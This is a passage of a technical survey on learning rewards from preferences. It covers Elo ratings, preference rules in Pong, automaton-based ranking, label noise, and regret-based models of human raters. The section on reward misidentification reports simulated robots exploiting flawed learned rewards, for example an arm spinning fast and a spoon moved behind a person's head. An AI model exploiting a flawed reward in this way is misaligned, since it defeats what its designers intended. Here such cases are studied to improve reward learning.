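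The order of the comparisons can also affect the ratings. If A beats C first, then B beats C, and then A beats B, B's rating ends at 1499.8 and the risky style comes out slightly ahead. The difference is too small to matter in training, but people who publish Elo ratings take precautions against it. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research, averages its ratings over 4,000 random orders of the comparisons.

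Under a scripted rule, A beats B every time, so the gap between their ratings keeps growing with more comparisons and has no finite limit. It grows more and more slowly, since a win over a much lower-rated opponent changes the ratings very little. Its size when training ends depends on K and on how often the software has compared the pair. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove that Elo ratings averaged over time come close to the players' true ratings if results follow the Bradley–Terry model. That result doesn't apply here because the model assumes that the weaker player sometimes wins.

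The ranking is more robust, but it can also be wrong. Let D be a game even worse than C, and suppose the software makes only two comparisons, in which A beats B and C beats D. B then has a rating of 1492 and C has 1508, although the rule ranks B higher. Tang and colleagues show that when every pair of players is equally likely to meet, Elo recovers the correct order in the long run, as long as a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. A rule that ranks games consistently meets this condition. When some pairs meet more often than others, the order can stay wrong no matter how many comparisons the software makes.

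A strategy can also have a higher average rating than another and still lose most comparisons against it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three actions whose Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, are 0, 120 and 382. Suppose an agent can either always take the middle action, or take the best one a third of the time and the worst one otherwise. The mixture has the higher average rating, at 127, but the middle action wins 50.5% of comparisons against it. If the agent could choose the best action every time, the two criteria would agree.

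### Five rules for Pong

Ju and colleagues wrote five preference rules for Pong. Under all of them, the game with the higher score is better. They differ in what happens when two games have the same score:

| Rule | Two wins by the same score | Two defeats by the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tie | Longer game is better |
| Reward | Tie | Tie |
| Ball control | Longer game is better | Longer game is better |
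| Aggressive | Shorter game is better | Longer game is better |
| Sudden death | Tie | Longer game is better |

Sudden death has the same preferences as the normal rule, but the game stops as soon as the agent falls five points behind. Strictly speaking, this early stop changes the environment.

The agent trained under the ball control rule learned to play longer games. Ju and colleagues write that the other models did not reach satisfactory conclusions, and that inappropriate preferences may fail to produce useful agents. Overall, they think preferences greatly influence their method and that changing them may change the final policy.

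It isn't clear what "satisfactory" means here. The other four agents may have played badly, or they may have played reasonably well without showing the style the rule was meant to produce. The result for the normal rule is especially puzzling because Ju and colleagues also used that rule for Pong in their main experiments, and report that their method outperformed several existing ones overall.

They also tried different rating scales, and the runs all settled at 2,100 to 2,400 steps. This is expected from the theory of Elo, because when K is a fixed fraction of the scale, doubling the scale doubles every gap between ratings. The ranking stays the same, and so does every choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Drawing one pair more often, by contrast, stretches some gaps more than others.

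The rules for the other games in the study are structured differently. In Space Invaders, where aliens approach the Earth unless the player shoots them, the longer game is better, and score only breaks ties. Ju and colleagues worried that an agent rewarded for points would ignore the front row of aliens to shoot the more valuable ones at the back. In BeamRider, they added the score to the number of steps, so one point was worth as much as one more step of survival. They varied the preferences only in Pong.

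### When the tie-breaks matter

All five rules compare scores first, so they can disagree only about pairs of trajectories with equal scores. The choice of rule therefore matters more when such pairs are common, and their frequency changes during training. These inferences are based on the wording of the rules, and Ju and colleagues did not test them.

An untrained agent loses nearly every game by about the maximum margin. Suppose it loses 80% of its games by 21 points and the rest by 20. Two games drawn at random then have the same score 68% of the time. Under the reward rule, those pairs are ties. The other rules rank them by length, so at this stage the tie-break supplies about two thirds of the labels and most of what the agent can learn from.

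Game length is useful to learn from at first. Every 21–0 defeat has 21 rallies, so a longer defeat usually means the agent hit the ball back more often. An agent trained with the reward rule gets no credit for this until it wins a point. This may be why the reward rule did poorly, even though it follows the game's score most closely.

As the agent improves, its scores spread out and the tie-break matters less. If the scores are spread evenly over 20 values, only 5% of pairs are tied. But if the agent becomes good enough to win every game 21–0, every pair is tied again. The tie-break alone then determines whether the agent should win slowly, win quickly or have no preference between the two.

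The normal, ball control and aggressive rules treat defeats the same way. Until the agent has won two games by the same score, all three rules produce identical labels, and any difference between the agents must come from chance. The preferences could therefore explain why the ball control agent did better only if the normal and aggressive agents failed after they had learned to win. Checking this would require knowing when the agents' behaviour diverged and how much it varies between runs with the same rule.

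Sudden death makes the tie-break even more important early on. Every game the agent loses this way ends with a score of −5, so length decides almost every comparison between defeats. The agent is in effect learning to delay falling five points behind. It also never practises coming back from a large deficit.

Spreading ratings evenly over steps may itself add a preference. Suppose ratings start at zero, a defeat is rated −8, and the agent treats its share at each step as an ordinary reward with a discount factor of 0.99. If the defeat lasts 1,000 steps, each step's reward is −0.008 and the discounted return from the start is about −0.8. If it lasts 4,000 steps, each step's reward is −0.002 and the return is about −0.2. For a win rated +8, the signs are reversed, so the shorter game has the higher return. Under all five rules, discounting would then favour long defeats and short wins, as the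 aggressive rule's tie-break does. It is unclear how strong this effect would be in Ju and colleagues' full algorithm.

### Limits of the Pong experiment

A longer game is weak evidence of a ball control strategy. A 21–0 defeat has 21 rallies and a 21–20 defeat has 41, so an agent that becomes more competitive will play longer games even if its rallies don't get longer. The average number of steps per rally would be a better measure because it would distinguish an agent that keeps the ball in play from one that trades quick points with its opponent.

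*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a test of a more detailed measure of style, based on the distance between samples of play. The experiment used 20 agents per game, five from each of four learning algorithms. The researchers treated each agent as having its own style and tested whether the measure could identify which agent had produced a sample. In Pong, it was right 92% of the time with the researchers' own method of grouping similar game states, and 34% of the time with raw pixels. If it could distinguish only between algorithms, it would have been right about 20% of the time, because each algorithm had five agents. So it must also have detected differences between agents that shared an algorithm and differed only in their random seed.

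Two Pong agents trained with the same algorithm and the same reward can play in recognisably different styles, so someone who compares only one agent per rule may mistake this variation for an effect of the rule.

Pong may also be unusual because its score has a fixed maximum and minimum, which makes equal scores common, and because the length of a game is closely related to skill. In a game with an unlimited score, two trajectories would rarely tie, so a tie-break might have almost no effect. The preferences also come from scripted rules, so they include none of the mistakes or changes of mind that human experts would introduce.

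A preference about style can have a much clearer effect when it counts even between trajectories with different scores. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a simulated arm has to reach a target. Trained on the task reward alone, it takes the most efficient path, which is clockwise. The researchers supplied labels that favoured counter-clockwise movement and treated every trajectory from the ordinary policy as non-preferred. An agent trained with the resulting reward took the counter-clockwise path to a small target, even though this earned less task reward. Under any of the five Pong rules, a trajectory with a lower score would have lost the comparison whatever its style.

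### Preferences from an automaton

The preference rules for Pong depend only on the final score and the length of the game. Many tasks depend on the order of events, which a formal automaton can express. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a *deterministic finite automaton*, a diagram of stages with arrows between them. Each event in a run either moves the automaton along an arrow to another stage or leaves it where it is.

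In one of their tasks, Dungeon Quest, an agent moves around a grid of 7 by 7 tiles. It has to find a key, use it to get a sword from a chest, pick up a shield and only then fight a dragon. The automaton keeps track of which of these subtasks the agent has completed. A program then gives each trajectory a score:

score = w_s × (subtasks completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subtask)

The distance is from the agent's last position to wherever it needs to go next. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d. With weights of 100 and 1, a run that gets the key scores 95 if it ends five tiles from the chest and 98 if it ends two tiles away. A run that ends beside the key without taking it scores −1. No two tiles in this grid are more than 12 moves apart, so the distance can never outweigh a completed subtask.

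Like the Pong rules, this rule therefore has one criterion that always comes first and another that breaks ties. The tie-break probably decides most comparisons early on here too, because an agent that moves at random will often complete no subtasks. But distance is a more direct guide to the task than the length of a Pong game. An agent that gets closer to the key is usually about to pick it up, whereas an agent that prolongs a rally may never learn to win one. Distance can still mislead when there are obstacles. One of the other grids has rivers, and an agent on the wrong bank may be two tiles from its target in a straight line but ten on foot. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that simple distances may not be enough in complex settings.

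The score is used only to rank trajectories, and the agent never receives it as a reward. A separate model learns a reward from the ranking. For each pair, its loss is

loss = max(0, m − (return of the better trajectory − return of the worse one))

With a margin m of 1 and returns of 3 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the returns apart. Once they differ by at least 1, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

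The reward at each step may depend on the automaton's current stage as well as the agent's position. In the two-lamp example, an automaton with a stage for "the first lamp is lit" would supply the missing memory.

The method has two versions. In the *static* version, an agent moves at random, the automaton ranks its runs, and the reward model learns from them once. In the *dynamic* version, the agent trains on the learned reward and produces new runs for the automaton to rank, and the cycle repeats until performance is stable. The static version needs less computation, but random runs may rarely reach the dragon, so the reward for the last part of the task may have to be extrapolated from few examples.

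### What the guarantee assumes

Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method leads to a nearly optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. A true return exists, and whenever the automaton ranks one trajectory above another, the true return of the better one is higher by at least some fixed amount.
2. The reward model is flexible enough to reproduce this ranking.
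3. With enough labelled pairs, the learned return is numerically close to the true return for most trajectories.
4. During training, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

If these assumptions hold, then with high probability the policy's average true return is within a small error of the best possible. Most of that error comes from the gap between the learned and true returns in the third assumption.

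That assumption is much stronger than it looks, because a perfect fit to the ranking doesn't determine the size of the returns. In the self-driving car example, with a margin of 1, the loss is zero whether a crash returns −50 or −100. The two values can't both be close to the truth, and they can lead to different policies.

The guarantee therefore depends on the information that an ordering leaves out. This matters less when actions have predictable outcomes, as they often do in small grids.

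The third assumption also covers only most trajectories from the distribution that produced the labels. A trained agent behaves very differently from a random one, so its trajectories may be among the exceptions. The dynamic version reduces this risk by labelling the agent's new behaviour as it appears.

### How the automaton's agents performed

Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. Four are set in grid worlds. In the fifth, a car collects items on hilly terrain with limited energy, and in the sixth, a warehouse robot has to scan, fetch and deliver goods. They compared the method with learning from a hand-written reward and with three methods that turn an automaton or a logical formula directly into rewards. The hand-written reward gave 3 points for each subtask completed in the right order, −1 for one done out of order, 9 for finishing correctly and −0.1 for every step.

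Alinejad and colleagues mainly measured the reward earned per step of experience. The dynamic version did best in two of the four grids after enough training. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often beat the alternatives. On the car and warehouse tasks, both versions outperformed every alternative. The agents also did well on grids with continuous coordinates, for which the researchers changed little beyond the distance measure and the learning algorithm.

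The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the competing methods depend on hand-chosen numbers. For the reward machine, one of these methods, the paper's main text describes a reward of 1 for each valid step through the automaton, while the appendix gives 5, plus 10 for finishing. Different values might have narrowed or widened the gap. Alinejad and colleagues would probably reply that their method is meant to avoid such choices.

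Another way to score trajectories starts with an agent that learns the same task in a simpler environment. The software records how valuable each transition of the automaton was to that agent on average, and a new trajectory's score is the sum of the values of its transitions. Agents trained on a combination of this score and the original one learned faster in larger grids, up to 20 by 20 tiles. But the first agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, so someone still had to define a reward for it.

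To check these transition scores, Alinejad and colleagues collected 200 trajectories in Dungeon Quest. The scores correlated at 0.87 with the reward the agent had earned and at 0.92 with the number of subtasks it had completed. Some correlation is unsurprising because the scores are built from estimates of future reward.

A more demanding test used 200 unfinished trajectories. A trained agent tried to complete the task 50 times from the point where each trajectory stopped. It succeeded 94% of the time after trajectories that scored above the median and 73% of the time after the others. The ranking therefore reflects how promising a position is as well as what the agent has already done.

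These tests all measure how well the agents perform, but an automaton can allow more than one strategy. In the bridge-building task, the agent needs both wood and iron before it goes to the factory, and the automaton accepts either order of collecting them. Reward and steps per episode don't show which order the agent learned, unless one route is longer.

The scoring program may still favour one order. The procedure Alinejad and colleagues describe takes the subtasks as a numbered list and measures the distance to the next item. If wood comes first on the list, an empty-handed agent that stops beside the wood scores higher than one that stops beside the iron. The agent could then learn to fetch wood first only because wood is listed first. Swapping the two items and training again would test this.

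## Experiments where the labels are predicted well and the policy still goes wrong

Alinejad and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover every trajectory that a trained agent might produce. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how bad the results can be, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a particular spot on a person's arm.

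A program labelled the comparisons using each task's true reward, so every label was correct. To get trajectories of varied quality, the researchers took an agent trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They made 324 trajectories this way and fitted a reward model to all 52,326 pairs. They tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, and trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

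| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, which means that the reward model has a low error on new comparisons, but an agent that maximises the learned reward scores poorly on the true reward.

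### How a small correlation takes over

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, not on the arm's speed. But in the training data, states with a high reward also tended to have slightly higher speeds, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight.

Suppose the learned reward at each step is −10 × distance + 0.1 × speed. In the labelled trajectories, distances run from 0 to 0.4 and speeds from 0 to 5. Distance can then change the reward by 4 points and speed by only 0.5, so the speed term rarely affects which trajectory scores higher, and the model predicts nearly all the comparisons correctly. But the agent can spin its arm at a speed of 100, which earns it 10 points per step, more than it could ever lose by missing the target. The labels could not correct this error because no labelled trajectory included speeds that high.

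In Feeding, the error involves the position of the spoon, which does matter to the task. The reward model should have learned the spoon's distance from the mouth regardless of direction, but it learned roughly the signed difference (+10 for a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, −10 for one 10 cm behind it). Most trajectories approached from the front, where a reward that rises as this number falls ranks every position correctly. But the same reward keeps rising once the spoon passes the mouth, so it is highest behind the head. The Itch Scratching model made the same error and also rewarded the movement of two of the arm's joints.

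Tien and colleagues scored both agents with the learned reward to check whether reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour it favours. The worse agent scored higher in Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. In Reacher, the spinning agent scored 45.0 and the agent trained on the true reward scored 3.4, although their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. The worse agent scored 277 against 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching.

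HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, gave the opposite result. Under a reward learned from 52,326 pairs, the agent trained on the true reward scored 816 and the agent trained on the learned reward scored 191. The learned reward favoured the right agent, but reinforcement learning had failed to find a policy that scored as well on it. Tien and colleagues think this task is easier to learn from preferences because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

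This failure differs from that of the agent that ran past the coin, which had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

### What makes misidentification more likely

More comparisons helped in one task, Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Over the same range, success rose only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and never got above about 1% in Itch Scratching. The extra pairs came from the same kind of trajectories, so they probably included few fast spins or spoons behind the head.

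Tien and colleagues also removed *distractors*, inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds in Reacher. Performance in Reacher improved drastically, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input. This remedy also requires knowing in advance what the expert's preferences depend on.

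A larger reward model can produce worse results. The researchers used EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent, to measure how far a smaller and a larger reward model were from the true reward. On trajectories like those used for fitting, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward (0.210 compared with 0.233). On the trajectories that agents produced during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.707 compared with 0.598). Only Feeding, with the largest dataset, improved steadily as the network grew.

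Hiding information from the reward model reduced success the most. When the Feeding reward model received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success was 4%. With that information, success was 97%, compared with 60% in the main experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn the preferences without this information. Something similar could happen whenever an expert judges by details that the reward model doesn't receive.

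Even with all the relevant information, a reward model may fail to learn a preference that combines several conditions. When a robot scratches an itch, the scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all of these measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

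### Fresh comparisons, sorted lists and stated reasons

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tried labelling the agent's new behaviour as it appeared, which had helped Christiano and colleagues in Pong. In each round, they took 10 trajectories from the current agent, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, and briefly updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a very low test error and the agent still did badly. They also tried subtracting a penalty when the agent's behaviour looked unlike the labelled trajectories, using a separate network trained in advance to estimate the difference. The agent exploited this network's errors too, and performance got even worse.

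Fresh labels can still help despite these results, since agents learn to walk well when labels arrive throughout training. But in some applications, an expert can label only a fixed set of recordings. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks for this situation, each with a deliberate spurious correlation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. A good run ends with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by standing still anywhere.

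IMPEC, the method Chen and colleagues use, sorts runs into one ranked list. It picks the run whose rank should reveal the most about the reward and places it by comparing it with a few runs already on the list. If the new run beats the third run, it must also beat every run below the third, so the software can fill in those labels itself. A list of 30 runs contains 435 pairs, but a binary search can build it with about 120 questions. However, one wrong answer can produce many wrong labels, and Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their experiments.

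In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's agents had an average true return of 17.7 over five runs (standard deviation 2.0), compared with 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) for the standard method. The standard method's results varied so much because some of its reward models learned the intended goal and others the spurious one. The same preferences and number of comparisons could thus produce two quite different strategies by chance. In a separate test with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, which is weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.08). The standard method needed about ten times as many comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC.

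Experts could also say why they prefer a trajectory. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers trained a standard reward model on images to judge how well the robot picked up the cube. It correctly predicted 83% of ordinary comparisons, but only 17% when the colours were swapped. This is much worse than guessing, so the model must have relied mainly on colour.

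The method adds a reason, such as "because the cube is larger", to each preference. A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits its representation of each trajectory into a part that lies along this vector and a remainder. It then trains the reward model to predict the preference from the first part. A single model was trained on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one. On the picking task with swapped colours, this model was right 96% of the time, compared with 53% for a standard model trained on the same tasks without the reasons.

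In a version without images, the researchers raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. The standard method, which learns from comparisons without reasons, soon stopped improving, while the method with reasons reached 91% on the picking task. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it reached 78%, compared with 54% for a standard model trained on that task alone. Agents trained on the rewards learned with reasons also succeeded more often. But a program supplied the reasons, and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

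### Teachers that make errors

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with scripted teachers that depart from perfect labelling in specific ways. Each teacher scores a segment A of H steps by a weighted sum of its true rewards:

S(A) = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(β (S(B) − S(A)))]

Here γ shrinks *earlier* rewards, unlike the discount factor in the return. The constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher score. The *oracle* has γ = 1 and an infinite β, so it always picks the segment with the higher total. Each of the other teachers changes one thing:

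- The *stochastic* teacher has β = 1.
- The *myopic* teacher has γ = 0.9, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.
- The *mistake* teacher reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time.
- The *equal* teacher declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold.
- The *skip* teacher gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold.

The threshold is a tenth of what the current agent earns in an average segment, so it rises as the agent improves.

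The stochastic teacher errs mainly on close comparisons. It is wrong 38% of the time when the totals differ by 0.5, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistake teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that no reward function can explain such labels. Suppose the oracle ranks A above B and B above C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a 10% error rate for each of these pairs only if both gaps are ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap between A and C is then 4.4, which implies a 1.2% error rate, but the teacher also gets this pair wrong 10% of the time.

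Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On a four-legged walking task, they did better with the equal and skip teachers than with the oracle. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, give figures for one of these algorithms, PEBBLE, which explores without a reward before it asks for any labels:

| Teacher | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammer (success) |
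|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Mistakes did by far the most harm, even though the researchers used at least twice as many labels at this error rate as at low ones. With 10% mistakes, PEBBLE still reached 749 on Walker and 93% on Button Press. The Hammer results vary so much between runs that the differences among the first four teachers mean little. Short-sightedness did little harm overall, perhaps because one moment of steady walking is much like another. It could matter more in a task where an early error has delayed consequences.

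Tien and colleagues used similar teachers and found that label errors can ruin a policy without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. Their stochastic teacher mislabeled less than 3% of pairs. The resulting reward model predicted test comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect labels, but the agent trained on it did far worse. In Feeding, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels when measured on trajectories like those used for fitting, with an EPIC distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165. On the trajectories from reinforcement learning, it was further away, at 0.164 compared with 0.130.

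### Filtering out wrong labels

RIME builds on PEBBLE and is designed to detect wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which the reward model gives a very low probability is probably wrong. RIME reverses labels with a probability below one in 1,000 and ignores others that fall below a higher cutoff. This cutoff changes during training, and on Walker it settled at 38%.

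With 30% of the labels reversed, RIME raised PEBBLE's results from 431 to 741 on Walker, from 125 to 301 on Quadruped, from 22% to 80% on Button Press and from 9% to 59% on Hammer. It failed on Walker when 45% of the labels were reversed, and on Cheetah, a running task, when 40% were, even with ten times as many labels.

Those errors were spread evenly over all pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depend on the trajectories. On Cheetah with 40% errors, RIME reached a return of 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. RIME looks for labels that contradict the reward model, and a wrong label on a pair the model is unsure about hardly contradicts it. But the effect depends on the task, and on Walker with 30% errors,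 RIME did better with errors on uncertain pairs (498) than with random ones (363). Across several kinds of structured error, the clearest pattern came at 10% errors, where structured errors did more harm than random ones 83% of the time.

In 94% of the settings on Cheetah, RIME was not the best of four algorithms, although the other three have no mechanism for detecting errors.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. In CartPole, where the agent must balance a pole, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's errors involved similar images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. The proportion of wrong labels therefore doesn't predict the final policy well unless we also know which pairs are mislabelled.

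*Similarity as Reward Alignment* learns a summary of the preferred examples as a group and rewards behaviour for resembling it, rather than judging individual labels. On fixed datasets with various label error rates, it did significantly better than competing methods, and its rewards correlated more closely with the true rewards.

### From scripted teachers to real experts

Because Tien and colleagues used scripted labels in their main experiment, they knew every label was correct. They also knew that an agent could learn each task from the true reward, so the bad policies had to come from the learned reward. A perfectly consistent human expert who labelled the same pairs would have produced the same policies.

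The experiments can't show how often this happens with real experts. The correlations in Tien and colleagues' data came partly from how they generated the trajectories, and other recordings would contain different correlations. Their teachers also add up a reward for each step, so a reward model of the standard form can always represent their preferences if it has the right inputs. Such a model may be unable to represent the preferences of an expert who wants exactly one of two lamps lit.

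People's errors may also follow different patterns from simulated ones. Lee and colleagues say that each of their simulated teachers, taken alone, may not model human behaviour exactly, and Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are closer to people's. Researchers still use the B-Pref teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, adapts them to test a method in which people judge one trajectory at a time.

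Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. They told the students only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn to do backflips, and trained a separate agent on each student's labels. With 100 labels, RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Yet nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a hand-written reward for backflips. RIME had failed on Cheetah at that error rate when the errors were random. The tasks are different, but the students' disagreements were also probably not random. The same hand-written reward had produced the less elegant backflip in Christiano and colleagues' experiment, so a student who preferred the more elegant of two backflips could have been counted as wrong.

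## What human raters mean by their choices

People can disagree with a scripted teacher without making a mistake, because they may judge the clips differently. The standard method assumes that a rater adds up the rewards in each clip and, apart from some noise, picks the clip with the larger total. If raters judge clips some other way, the software can learn the wrong reward even from sincere labels. Two teams that make different assumptions about how raters choose can also get different policies from the same labels.

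### Rewards collected and chances missed

Suppose the tile robot gets a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its charger, and the floor is dry. Two clips start five tiles from the charger and last two moves each. The robot moves two tiles closer in clip A and two tiles further away in clip B. Most people would prefer A, although the total reward is −2 in both.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair of clips to criticise the usual assumption. They call the sum of the rewards in a segment its *partial return*. The partial-return model, which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to these sums, gives a 50% chance of preferring A. Knox and colleagues propose using *regret* instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V for the return that the best policy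 would collect from a given state onward. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B)]

V is −5 at the start of both clips. Clip A ends three tiles from the charger, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven tiles away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer A about 98% of the time.

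The two models also lead to different rewards. Software based on partial return can fit the raters' preference for A only by giving moves toward the charger a higher reward than moves away from it. Software based on regret can keep the true reward of −1 for every move, because that reward already predicts the preference for A.

Regret also depends on how a clip starts, which matters when two clips start in different situations. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. A second car starts on course for the wall but only scrapes it. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has touched the wall, but the second clip has the lower regret because its car did as well as it could from where it started.

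When outcomes are random, the regret of a step is V(state) − Q(state, action), where Q is the average return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. This version of regret doesn't depend on luck. If a lottery ticket costs more than it pays on average, buying one has positive regret even if it wins.

### What perfect labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret contain enough information to find the best policy. Suppose a dataset includes every pair of segments of some fixed length, each labelled infinitely many times. Any reward that fits these labels as well as possible then has the same best policies as the true reward. The proof relies on the best behaviour having zero regret and all other behaviour having more. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each state, whether or not the raters make errors.

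Judging by regret would solve the problem with the self-driving car, where ordinary comparisons couldn't distinguish a crash worth −50 from one worth −100. A single comparison between a drive and parking would show which policy is better. If a crash is worth −50, driving is the better policy, so an expert who judges by regret would prefer even a drive that ended in a crash to parking. If a crash is worth −100, the same expert would prefer parking even to a drive that ended safely.

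Labels based on partial return do not guarantee this, even when all outcomes are certain. Suppose a robot can leave a building by a near exit, in one step with a penalty of 2, or by a far exit, in two steps with equal penalties. If raters compare single steps and never make errors, their labels show only that a step toward the far exit has a smaller penalty than the step through the near exit. The labels are the same whether the far exit's steps have penalties of 0.5 each, which makes it the better route, or 1.5 each, which makes it the worse one. A rater who judged by regret would prefer whichever step belonged to the better route.

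The theorem assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour and that they disregard luck. But few people would rate a drive that ended in a crash above leaving the car parked, even if driving had been a sensible gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which of the two they judge. They collected human preferences only for a task in which every outcome is certain.

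### The delivery experiment

In that task, a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. Each move loses 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and explained the rewards as sums of money. The participants practised driving the van and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

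The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the choices, using the true reward and the cross-entropy loss on held-out data. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The partial-return model therefore gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%, so the regret model was better but neither predicted people's choices precisely. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

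To see how the assumption affects the policy, the researchers learned rewards from the same human labels under each model and computed the best policy for each reward. A policy counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

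The researchers gave the partial return model an advantage by collecting a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without this batch, its policies did worse than random ones.

But the regret model is harder to use. Whenever fitting changes the reward, the best policy and every value of V may change too. Knox and colleagues estimate V from a set of policies prepared in advance, so they don't have to solve the task again each time. This is manageable on a small grid but much harder in a complex task.

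### When advantage stands in for reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that methods based on partial return work as well as they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on the *advantage* of an action, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the charger example, a move toward the charger has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2.

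Both preference models add up one number per step for each trajectory and put the difference between the two sums into the same logistic curve. If the labels reflect regret but the software fits the partial return model, it therefore learns estimates of the advantage. The agent then trains on these estimates as though they were rewards.

This does no harm if the estimates are exact. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Learning is also easier, because the reward at each step shows immediately whether the action was good. In Knox and colleagues' tests on small grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the estimated advantage than with the true reward.

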